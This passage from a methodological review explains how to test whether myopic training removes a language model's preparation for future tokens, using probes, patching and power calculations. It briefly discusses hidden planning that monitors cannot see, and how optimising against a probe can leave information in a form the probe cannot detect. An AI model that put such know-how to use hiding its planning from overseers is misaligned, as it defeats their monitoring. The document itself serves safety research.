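More padding raised the unrestricted model's accuracy and lowered the myopic model's. Wu and colleagues think the myopic model fails to use the extra positions, and that a longer input also makes it harder to attend to the right digits. This difficulty with attention could lower accuracy even if the models did not differ in lookahead. The unrestricted model's improvement is therefore better evidence of advance computation than the myopic model's decline.

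They did not probe these models. A useful next step would be to check whether intermediate results, such as partial products, can be decoded at the padding zeros in the unrestricted model but not in the myopic one.

Such a test can miss the effect of the restriction if the problems are too easy or too hard. In a separate experiment on multiplying numbers of up to eight digits, the restriction made a large difference only at intermediate lengths. Both models multiplied short numbers almost perfectly, and both mostly failed to multiply eight-digit numbers by five-digit ones, with 6% accuracy for the unrestricted model and 5% for the myopic one.

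### Removing pre-caching, circuit sharing or both

Rofin and colleagues separated circuit sharing from pre-caching with a method they call untied training. The model uses one set of weights before a chosen position and another from that position on. The later part can still attend to the earlier part's hidden states, and unless training is also myopic, gradients from the later part's losses still reach the earlier weights. But because the two parts don't share weights, a feature that the later weights learn doesn't automatically appear in the earlier part.

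They trained four kinds of model, combining tied or untied weights with ordinary or myopic training, and used ten random seeds for each. They tested the models on their two counting tasks. In Majority, the answer is the most common of ten random tokens, and in Conditioned Majority, it is the token that most often followed the letter A. The table shows accuracy on the first answer.

| Training | What it removes | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
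|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tied | Nothing | 100% | 99% |
| Ordinary, untied | Circuit sharing | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic, tied | Pre-caching | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic, untied | Both | 96% | 76% |

The researchers then trained a separate linear probe for each position on the hidden state after the first layer. They trained the probes to identify the most common token so far in Majority, and whether the previous token was A in Conditioned Majority. Neither feature helps predict the next token during the random part of the sequence.

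On both tasks, removing pre-caching or circuit sharing made the feature harder to decode in that part of the sequence, and models with neither represented it most weakly. These results are good evidence that a probe can detect the effect of myopic training, at least when the feature is known and useless for the immediate prediction. They also confirm that the usual kind of myopic model, which has shared weights, retains some of the feature.

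Majority gives the clearer comparison because the myopic model with tied weights solved the task perfectly, so its lower probe scores can't come from a failure to learn the task. In Conditioned Majority, both myopic models failed. This is expected when pre-caching is removed, but a model that failed for an unrelated reason could produce similar probe scores.

For Conditioned Majority, Rofin and colleagues found no clear pattern in which part of the gradient had produced the marks on tokens that follow A in the ordinary tied model. They suspect that the model learned a less robust shortcut instead of the two-layer solution they expected. A high score on a task therefore doesn't guarantee that the unrestricted model prepares the feature a researcher plans to probe.

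### Othello and children's stories

Rofin and colleagues also compared myopic and ordinary six-layer transformers trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Probes recovered the board state much less accurately from the myopic model. But that model also predicted legal moves less accurately, and a model that predicts moves worse for any reason would probably represent the board worse too. The comparison used only one seed of each model, so chance could also have contributed to the difference.

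A comparison within the ordinary model is easier to interpret, because differences in skill between models can't affect it. Probes decoded the squares that affect the next legal moves more accurately than the others, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Measuring the same difference in the myopic model would help show whether the restriction works as intended. If it does, scores should fall more for squares that don't affect the next moves than for squares that do.

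The natural-language experiment probed the TinyStories models for ten parts of speech, ten grammatical relations and the token's position in the original story, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. Probe accuracy did not differ significantly between the myopic and ordinary models.

The models themselves had very different losses, 3.29 and 2.53, which correspond to perplexities of about 27 and 13. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Probing for the wrong property can therefore miss a large effect of the restriction.

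Story position looked more likely than grammar to depend on pre-caching. In the middle layers of the ordinary model, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did. But the probes could still read story position from the myopic models, which may have learned it another way.

None of these language probes was designed to predict a later token. Searches of preprints and the web on 5 December 2026 found no study that decoded future tokens or rhymes from a myopically trained language model. The most direct test of whether myopic training removes this information from a language model therefore appears to be missing from the literature.

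### Comparisons that add lookahead

Researchers have made closer comparisons in the opposite direction, by changing training in ways that may add information about later tokens. Czinczoll and colleagues, whose extra objectives generally made later tokens easier to decode, also measured what this cost the model:

anticipation cost = increase in next-token loss / gain in future-token accuracy

The loss in model performance was about a hundred times as large for two of the methods as for the best one. A study of a restriction could report the same two quantities, since a method has little value if it makes later tokens harder to decode only by making the model worse at everything.

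In this comparison, the methods with more parameters received 12% to 21% more training tokens than the others, so that they would not be undertrained. Some of the difference in probe accuracy could therefore come from the additional data.

*Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B with LayerSkip, a version fine-tuned to predict the next token from its early layers as well as its last one. The researchers trained a separate linear reader for each layer and each of the next three tokens, using the same text for both models. They conclude that training early layers to predict the next token puts more information about future tokens into the intermediate hidden states.

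Later tokens became easier to decode even though the added losses explicitly reward only the immediate next token, which is a useful warning for anyone testing a restriction. A likely explanation is that an early layer that already predicts the next token also helps a probe predict the one after it. However, LayerSkip had also received more training than the original model, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the new losses.

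A researcher comparing different architectures also has to choose which hidden states to probe. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) probes TinyStories models at 20 look-ahead distances. For a multi-token model, it uses the hidden state just before the model branches into separate prediction heads, because that state should be the most informative about later tokens. Myopic and ordinary models share an architecture, so a researcher can probe the same layers and positions in both.

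### Setting up a fair comparison

The two models should have the same size, starting weights, training data, order of examples and number of updates. Monea and colleagues matched the seed and data order when they compared architectures. In myopic training, detaching a hidden state changes the gradient but not the numbers the model computes, so the two models should have the same loss on the first batch, apart from rounding. Researchers can check this with dropout turned off, because dropout randomly removes parts of the computation. If the losses differ by more than rounding, the code has changed something besides the gradient.

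Training both models from scratch gives the clearest comparison, because no pre-cached features can remain from earlier training. If that takes too much compute, both models should start from the same checkpoint and receive the same amount of fine-tuning. Including the original checkpoint as a third model shows how much of any change comes from the additional training alone. Probing several checkpoints during fine-tuning also helps, because if the restricted model's scores are still falling at the end, the fine-tuning was probably too short to show the restriction's full effect.

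Model size limits which tests make sense. The largest myopic language model that Wu and colleagues trained had 2.8 billion parameters. Ma and Rui found that, in couplets, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the newline. The smallest model in which *What's the plan?* found a pronounced effect of steering there had 9 billion parameters. A 2.8-billion-parameter model probably has no plan at the newline for a restriction to remove, so finding no difference between restricted and unrestricted models of that size would be weak evidence about the restriction. For a test based on rhyme, fine-tuning a larger model known to use the newline is more promising.

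Before training any probes, the researcher should check that both models can do the task, which for couplets means measuring how often each model rhymes. If the unrestricted model rhymes 80% of the time and the restricted one 30%, probe accuracy could differ simply because the restricted model produces fewer rhymes. To address this, the researcher can add an earlier checkpoint of the unrestricted model that rhymes about as often as the restricted one, or make the task easier until both models succeed.

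Each model needs its own probe, because training can lead two models to store the same information along different directions. A probe trained on one could then fail on the other even if the information were present in both. The probes should have the same form, the same number of training examples and the same tuning. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* held out 10% of its data to decide when to stop training each probe. The choice of layer also needs separate data, and the final test items should not be used for either decision.

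The probe's target is normally the text the model goes on to write. The two models will write different continuations, and one model's may be more predictable, for example because it keeps using the same few rhymes. The text-only baseline therefore has to be trained and tested separately on each model's own output. A second test on shared, human-written text is also worthwhile because it gives both models the same items, although it no longer measures what each model is about to write.

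The sine task is a good positive control, a test where the restriction should have a clear effect. It needs only a two-layer model, and the researcher can reuse the main experiment's code for the gradient block and the probes. After the first layer, a linear probe should recover the sine well from the unrestricted model and much less well from the myopic one. An untrained model is a useful lower baseline, since even random layers compute some non-linear functions of x. If the probe can't separate the trained models on this task, a null result on language is very weak evidence that the restriction has no effect there.

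Majority can serve as a second control. A correctly restricted model should still encode the most common token to some extent, because it shares weights across positions. The probe's score on Majority therefore shows how high a probe can score when the gradient block is working.

Patching, done after probing, should target the same position in both models. Each model's donor states should come from that same model, because one model's states may not be meaningful in the other. Even if a probe can still decode the rhyme, patching the newline in a restricted model should have little effect on it. If none of 200 independent patched lines takes the donor's rhyme, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. But lines from the same pair of prompts are not independent, so 200 lines from five pairs would justify much less confidence.

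### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests each model on 200 couplets and gets these hypothetical results. Each model's baseline comes from its own output.

| | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Probe correct | 124 (62%) | 90 (45%) |
| Baseline correct | 80 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| Only the probe correct | 57 | 30 |
| Only the baseline correct | 13 | 20 |
| Gain over baseline | 22 points | 5 points |

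The difference between the two probes is 17 percentage points. If the couplets are independent, its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) = 0.096

or about 10 points. The true difference is therefore probably between 7 and 27 points, and the upcoming rhyme word is harder to decode from the restricted model. Comparing the two gains instead of the raw accuracies gives the same difference and almost the same margin, because the baselines happen to be equal.

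The restricted model's gain is much less certain. Its margin of error is about 7 points, so the gain could be anywhere from −2 to 12 points. The restriction may have removed everything beyond the baseline, or it may have left more than half of the unrestricted model's 22-point gain. The lack of statistical significance therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

To support that claim, the researcher has to decide beforehand the largest gain that would count as negligible. Suppose the limit is 3 points. If the probe and baseline disagree on a quarter of the items, as they do for the restricted model here, reducing the margin of error to 3 points takes about 1,070 items. That would be just enough if the measured gain were exactly zero, so a realistic test needs more.

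### How many items to test

The number of items needed to detect a difference of d between two probes with accuracies near p is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of items per model. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With accuracies near 50%, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 1,570 items per model.

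| True difference | Items per model for 80% power | Chance of detecting it with 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 7% |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 17% |
| 10 points | 390 | 52% |
| 20 points | 98 | 98% |

Ma and Rui tested each model on 200 items. A test set of that size is enough to detect a very large effect of a restriction, but it would miss a 5-point effect about five times out of six.

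These figures assume that the two models are tested on separate items. Testing both on the same text allows the probes to be compared item by item, which removes some of the noise from differences in item difficulty. If one probe is right and the other wrong on 25% of the items, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 780 items instead of 1,570.

Related items have the opposite effect. Couplets with the same first rhyme word tend to be easy or hard together, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated couplets. For groups of m items whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is

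n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 1,570 couplets are worth only about 830 independent ones.

### Variation between training runs

All these margins describe uncertainty about two particular models. Another pair trained the same way with different random seeds could give a different result, and testing more couplets does not reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of seeds.

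Results can vary widely between training seeds. Czinczoll and colleagues tested their models on Countdown, a number puzzle that requires planning. Three models trained with the same method but different seeds solved 39%, 18% and 48% of the held-out problems. That method was unusually unstable, since results from ordinary training varied by only about 1.4 points, but a researcher who trained only one model with each method could not have known this.

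If probe accuracy in the worked example had a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, the margin on the 17-point difference would rise from about 10 points to about 15 with one run of each model. Even with an unlimited number of couplets, it would still be about 11. With three runs of each model and 200 new couplets for each run, the margin would be about 12, including an allowance for estimating the variation from so few runs.

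Three runs of each model are a reasonable minimum for a claim about a training method. To save compute, a researcher can repeat the comparison at a smaller size. Monea and colleagues ran their main experiments with one seed, then repeated one of the smaller ones with three and confirmed that the improvement was larger than the variation between runs. Smaller repeats are less reassuring for a lookahead restriction, because the amount of pre-caching may depend on model size.

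## How the comparison can give a wrong verdict

A difference between two models that is consistent across seeds still needs an explanation. A restricted model can show a strong probe signal even though the restriction works, which is a false alarm. The signal can also vanish while the model still prepares for later words, which is false reassurance. More data won't fix most of these errors, because they come from what the probe detects and what text the two models generate.

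### Future words in a properly restricted model

Breadcrumbs, features that help both the next prediction and later ones, are the most likely cause of a false alarm. The typical sign is that both models score about the same at short distances in ordinary text, even though the gradient check shows no leak.

To test for them, a researcher can remove the direction the probe relies on and see which predictions change. If w is the direction and h the hidden state, the new state is

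h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Rofin and colleagues computed Q for learned features in Gemma 2 2B, where Q is the change in later predictions divided by the change in the next-token prediction. Q ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700, and the highest value was for a feature for class and method definitions in code. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, so it mattered almost entirely for the next token.

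The same calculation should work for a direction taken from a probe. If removing that direction from the restricted model mainly worsens the next prediction, breadcrumbs explain the signal. The ratio means little when neither prediction changes much, so Rofin and colleagues excluded about 1,800 of 16,384 features.

A high Q doesn't prove that the restriction failed, because circuit sharing can also put a feature where it has no immediate use. Just before the end of a couplet, even a myopic model has to work out the rhyme. The weights that do this also run at the newline, and they may produce some of the same information there. In the Majority task, Rofin and colleagues found that circuit sharing was the main source of the running tally during the random tokens. Direct learning became the main source at the tenth token, where the model first needed the tally for its next prediction.

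Inspecting the feature won't distinguish circuit sharing from a plan. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features involved in planning "accountant" seem simply to represent the word, whether or not the model is planning. Untied training is a better test. For couplets, a researcher could train a myopic model from scratch with one set of weights through the newline and another for the second line. Training on the rhyme word would then never update the weights used at the newline. If the rhyme can no longer be decoded there, circuit sharing probably made it decodable before.

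### Features left over from ordinary training

If a restriction begins in fine-tuning, the model may already have learned features that prepare for later tokens. Myopic training stops rewarding those features but doesn't directly remove them. They disappear only if next-token training overwrites them or weight decay shrinks them.

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each update. If nothing else changes a weight, the share that remains after N updates is about

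e^(−ηλN)

where η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. The longest Pythia run by Wu and colleagues had about 156,000 updates and a learning rate of 0.00008. With the decay of 0.01 that they used for GPT-2, at least 88% of an unused weight would remain at the end. With a decay of 0.1, at least 29% would. Even a large reduction need not lower the probe's score, because a linear probe can make up for a fainter feature by using larger weights of its own.

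Leftover features can also pass a causal test. When the code cuts the gradient before the key and value weights, the loss at a later position still trains the model to read earlier hidden states. Fine-tuning can therefore teach the model to make better use of an old feature even though it no longer rewards the computation that produces it. A successful patch at the newline would then show that the model uses the feature, but not that the restriction failed to remove the incentive to compute it.

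The usual sign of leftovers is a probe score that starts near the original checkpoint's and falls during fine-tuning. But a steady score doesn't rule them out, because a feature can last indefinitely if nothing disturbs it. A more direct test is to remove the feature's direction from the weights that write it and then continue the restricted training. Breadcrumbs and shared circuits should return because training still rewards them somewhere, while leftovers should not.

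Researchers could use the sine task to estimate, with little compute, how long features left over from normal training last under myopic training. They could train the two-layer model normally until a probe can decode sin(10x), then switch to myopic training and repeat the probe every few hundred updates. Probing a myopic model trained from scratch would give the baseline to which the score should eventually fall. Wu and colleagues reported losses and benchmark scores for their fine-tuned Pythia models but no probe results, so no one has yet measured how long these features last in language models.

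When the restriction starts during training probably matters too. In the TinyStories models, Rofin and colleagues saw pre-caching begin to contribute to the story-position feature only partway through training. A restriction that starts before such a transition would leave less pre-caching behind than one that starts after it.

### Information that has moved

A probe can score lower simply because the information is somewhere else. When this happens, the score typically falls sharply at the tested position, while the model still rhymes as often and predicts later tokens about as well as before.

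In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme reaches the newline at about layer 30, and Ma and Rui found that patching the comma just before it had almost no effect at any layer. If a restricted model stored the rhyme at the comma, or shifted its transfer to the newline by a few layers, a test of the newline at layer 33 alone could miss it.

The last layer is an especially poor place to look for preparation for future tokens. Attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below, so later positions never read the last layer's output, which is used only to predict the next token. A feature stored for later use must therefore be available in an earlier layer, and it may have weakened by the last one.

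A complete gradient block gives a model no particular reason to move information around. With a partial restriction, such as one that covers only some layers or distances, training still rewards preparation along any open route, so there is a greater risk that the model may move information to places a probe doesn't examine. The architecture designed by Monea and colleagues deliberately separates inserted prediction tokens from ordinary positions. A researcher who probed only the inserted tokens could conclude that the model prepares very little, even if the ordinary positions contained a good deal of preparation.

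To check for relocation, the researcher should probe every layer at each position from the end of the first line to the rhyme, then patch the positions both separately and together. A probe that reads many positions at once needs a stronger text-only baseline because it has access to most of the text.

Information about future tokens can also remain in the hidden state but change form. When a linear probe's score falls, a small non-linear probe can still recover this information, but that would not show that the model had already chosen the word.

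If developers train a model to lower a probe's score, or choose the version with the lowest score, they may get a model that still contains information about future tokens but in a form that probe can't detect. The score is then no longer independent evidence that the information is gone.

### When the restricted model is worse at the task

A model that rarely rhymes gives a probe few rhymes to find. Suppose that in both models the probe identifies the last word in 60% of lines that rhyme and 10% of lines that don't. If the unrestricted model rhymes 80% of the time and the restricted model 30%, the overall accuracies are

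0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

The probe's overall accuracy falls 25 points even though its accuracy on each kind of line hasn't changed. Scoring the two kinds separately would show this.

However, the separate scores can hide a real effect. A restricted model may rhyme less often because it no longer prepares the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that far fewer planning features were active when the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. If a restriction caused failures of this kind, comparing only the successes would exclude the cases where the restriction had worked.

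As a second task, the researcher can give both models the same couplets with only the last word missing and ask them to supply it. This requires the ability to rhyme but no preparation, because the missing word is the next one. If the restricted model does as well as the other on this task but writes fewer rhyming lines of its own, the restriction has probably reduced its preparation. If it does worse on both tasks, it may simply have become worse at rhyming.

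### When the output is harder to predict

The restricted model's text may also have become less predictable. The model might choose among more rhymes, or choose between them based on small details of the first line. A probe would then score lower even if the hidden states contained as much information as before. The text-only baseline will usually fall too, but not necessarily by the same amount.

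Probing each model's hidden states for both models' rhymes can separate the two explanations. Both models read the same first lines, and each of the four combinations of hidden states and rhymes has its own probe. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Hidden states from | Rhymes written by | Accuracy if the output became less predictable | Accuracy if the states lost information |
|---|---|---|---|
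| Unrestricted model | Unrestricted model | 60% | 60% |
| Unrestricted model | Restricted model | 45% | 58% |
| Restricted model | Unrestricted model | 58% | 45% |
| Restricted model | Restricted model | 45% | 45% |

An ordinary comparison uses only the top and bottom rows, where both explanations give the same drop from 60% to 45%. The explanations differ in the middle rows. In practice, each model's states will probably predict its own text a little better, so both middle rows may be somewhat lower than shown.

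A test that is too small can also make a restriction seem to work when it doesn't. If the margin of error for the restricted model's gain includes both zero and the unrestricted model's gain, only more items or training runs can show whether the restriction worked.

### Plans in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model might write that the line should end in "night" and then compose the couplet. A text-only baseline given this reasoning can predict the rhyme as well as the probe can, so the probe's gain over the baseline may fall to zero even though the model explicitly planned the ending.

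A gradient block doesn't prevent a model from writing out a plan and then using it. If the training text contains written plans, writing the next word of a plan is ordinary next-token prediction, and the model can attend to the plan when it writes the couplet that follows. Later reinforcement learning can make written plans more common by rewarding good final answers.

If a model writes out its plan before answering, the data would show more text before the answer and a better text-only baseline. To check whether the model follows its written plan, a researcher can change "night" to "light" in the reasoning and see whether the couplet changes too. Running the model without written reasoning shows how much it can still do.

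Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the restriction. Hanna and Ameisen are concerned about planning that a monitor can't see. A restriction that moved plans into readable text would reduce that problem if the text reflected what the model was doing, but the model would still be planning.

### Probes on new models and new text

Reusing a probe can cause false reassurance even when the information has stayed in the same layer and position. Suppose the restricted model stores everything that the unrestricted one does, but a rotation R has changed the directions, so that h becomes Rh. A probe with weights W will now usually fail. A new probe with weights WRᵀ will do exactly as well as the old one, because

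WRᵀ(Rh) = Wh

A low score from the old probe and a high score from a newly trained one indicate that the hidden states still contain the information, but in different coordinates.

Recent studies disagree about how often old probes fail. None of them decoded future tokens, so they offer only indirect evidence about lookahead.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is correct. The probes were worse at separating correct from incorrect answers when their training data left out the dataset under test, and they largely failed when the training data came from a different task. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of data still worked well, so the hidden states still contained the information. The problem was worse for longer answers, which is a reason for caution when a probe trained on short couplets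 is used on long prose.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to decode language learners' proficiency from their writing. Performance fell by 37.9% on unfamiliar collections of text, and the study suggests that the probes had partly learned to recognize the language and topic. The language model that gave the best results on unfamiliar text also varied irregularly from layer to layer. A rhyme probe could similarly rely on topic if, say, most of its training couplets about soldiers ended in "fight".

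*Legible Failures* (2026) used probes to detect when a model confuses which details in a text belong together. Across six models, a probe that was not retrained outperformed the model's own confidence by an average of 0.100 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136) when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. The probe did better for every model under each of these changes. But the changes were all within one task, and in other conditions the probe did worse than confidence for one model, which was also the model where its advantage on familiar data was smallest.

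*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes transferred successfully between models. A distilled model is trained to imitate another model's outputs, which is a different change from blocking gradients, but the result is still a counterexample to the idea that further training always breaks an old probe.

An old probe is worth running only alongside a newly trained one. When the kind of text changes, comparing the two shows whether the old probe learned the wrong cue or the hidden state no longer contains the information.

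### What a small model can't rule out

A null result on a small model is weak evidence about a large one, since several studies have found that signs of planning and pre-caching grow with model size. In a small model, even tests that should succeed may fail. When Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line at every layer, the share of lines that took the new rhyme rose steadily with model size across the Qwen3 family.

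| Qwen3 model size | Lines that took the new rhyme |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1% |
| 1.7B | 15% |
| 4B | 42% |
| 8B | 53% |
| 14B | 63% |
| 32B | 76% |

The last word directly sets the rhyme, so patching it should have a large effect in any model that rhymes reliably. It had almost no effect in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, so if patching the newline in that model failed to change the rhyme, that would not be evidence for or against a restriction.

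Extrapolating from several small models to a larger one is also unreliable. Patching the newline did almost nothing in the three smaller Gemma-3 models but had an effect in the 27-billion-parameter one.

The verdict can also depend on which words are tested. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning develops faster with scale than backward planning. At some sizes, a restriction could therefore reduce a model's control over the last word without affecting the earlier words, because neither the restricted nor the unrestricted model adapts them to the last word. A test of only the earlier words would then show no difference.

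### Reading the probe and the causal test together

The table below covers a probe and a patching test at the same position in the restricted model. For the probe, "present" means that it beats a good text-only baseline. For the patching test, it means that replacing the hidden state changes the later word.

Neither test directly measures whether training gave a model an incentive to prepare for future tokens. Ordinary training rewards this preparation in both Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, yet patching the newline had a large effect only in Gemma. Judging that incentive therefore still requires the gradient check and the model's full training history.

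| Probe signal | Causal effect | Incentive | Information | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Fits a failed restriction, but also breadcrumbs, circuit sharing or leftover features | The hidden state contains information about the later word that the baseline could not infer | The later word depends on something in this state, probably including what the probe decoded |
| Present | Absent | Weak evidence either way, since breadcrumbs often produce this result | The hidden state contains information about the later word that the baseline could not infer | No use found at this position, though the model may rely on a copy elsewhere |
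| Absent | Present | Unclear, since the effect could come from preparation or from features that serve the next token | The state probably contains relevant information in a form the probe missed | The later word depends on something in this state, which a stronger probe may identify |
| Absent | Absent | Fits a working restriction, but also a model too small or too unskilled to plan | None found here, which is convincing only if the same probe succeeds on the unrestricted model | None found here, which is convincing only if the same patch works on the unrestricted model and other positions show no effect |
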